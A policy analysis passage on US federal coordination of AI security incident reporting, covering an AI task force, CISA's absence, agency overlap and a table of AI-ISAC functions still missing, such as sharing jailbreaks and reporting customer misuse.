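The task force met again on November 12. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), based on a Reuters report, members discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Michael described progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The task force announced no rule or legal protection, and Reuters gave no date for another meeting.

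Those standards could matter a great deal to frontier developers, but they would mix voluntary sharing with reporting incidents to the government. E-ISAC and the Frontier Model Forum both try to keep the two separate. A task force with a subcommittee on law enforcement would probably make a developer's lawyers even more cautious. Clayton could reassure them by publishing rules on who sees a company's report before asking companies to submit any.

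CISA's absence from the task force has drawn the most criticism. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA has run the main federal channels for cyber threats for years, and operators knew whom to call there, at least before so many staff left. A new group would have to rebuild those relationships. However, CISA may be contributing out of public view, and a task force close to the president might settle disputes between agencies that CISA could not settle.

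Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told CyberScoop in August that any attempt to name a federal lead for AI security would cause a turf war. By autumn, Treasury was managing Gold Eagle, the NSA's director was responsible for deciding which models count as dangerous, and the Action Plan still assigned the AI-ISAC to DHS and its partners. A developer with a security problem to report might reasonably contact any of these agencies.

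### Which jobs of an AI-ISAC remain undone

Federal bodies now cover some of what an AI-ISAC might do. They are strongest on flaws in ordinary software and weakest on exchanges between developers.

| Job | Who does it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Getting software flaws repaired when people find them with AI | Gold Eagle, CERT/CC and several private projects | Published results and enough analysts |
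| Warning infrastructure operators about attacks made with AI | Existing ISACs; the task force is discussing how to encourage reports | A settled route for warnings from developers that spot the misuse |
| Assessing dangerous abilities before release | The voluntary framework under the executive order | Abilities other than hacking, and a dependable way to warn other developers |
| Giving developers intelligence about who is targeting them | The NSA's AI Security Center and individual agencies | A regular forum where all the main developers can compare what they see |
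| Exchanging jailbreaks and signs of poisoned training data | The Frontier Model Forum, for six companies | Most other developers |
| Learning from near misses | The Forum, in principle; the task force is discussing standards for incident reports | A channel for all developers that keeps lessons separate from enforcement |

Accepting more kinds of reports is not enough for Gold Eagle to fill the remaining gaps. VINCE helps the finder of a flaw reach the people who can fix it, and the case ends once they have repaired the software and told users. A jailbreak may have no complete fix, so developers need to keep comparing defenses, which requires an ongoing group more than a queue of cases. An ANCHOR-CI council could bring such a group together, but mainly to advise officials.

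It is less clear who should receive reports of misuse. If Alder notices a customer using its model to look for weaknesses in small water utilities, it can identify a suspicious account and possible victims, but it may have no software flaw to report to Gold Eagle. The task force coordinates policy and has not announced a desk that takes urgent calls. Alder could tell CISA, the FBI, the water sector's ISAC and the states' center, but each might reach a different set of utilities. An AI-ISAC with staff on duty could take one report, remove details that identify the customer, and send it to all four.
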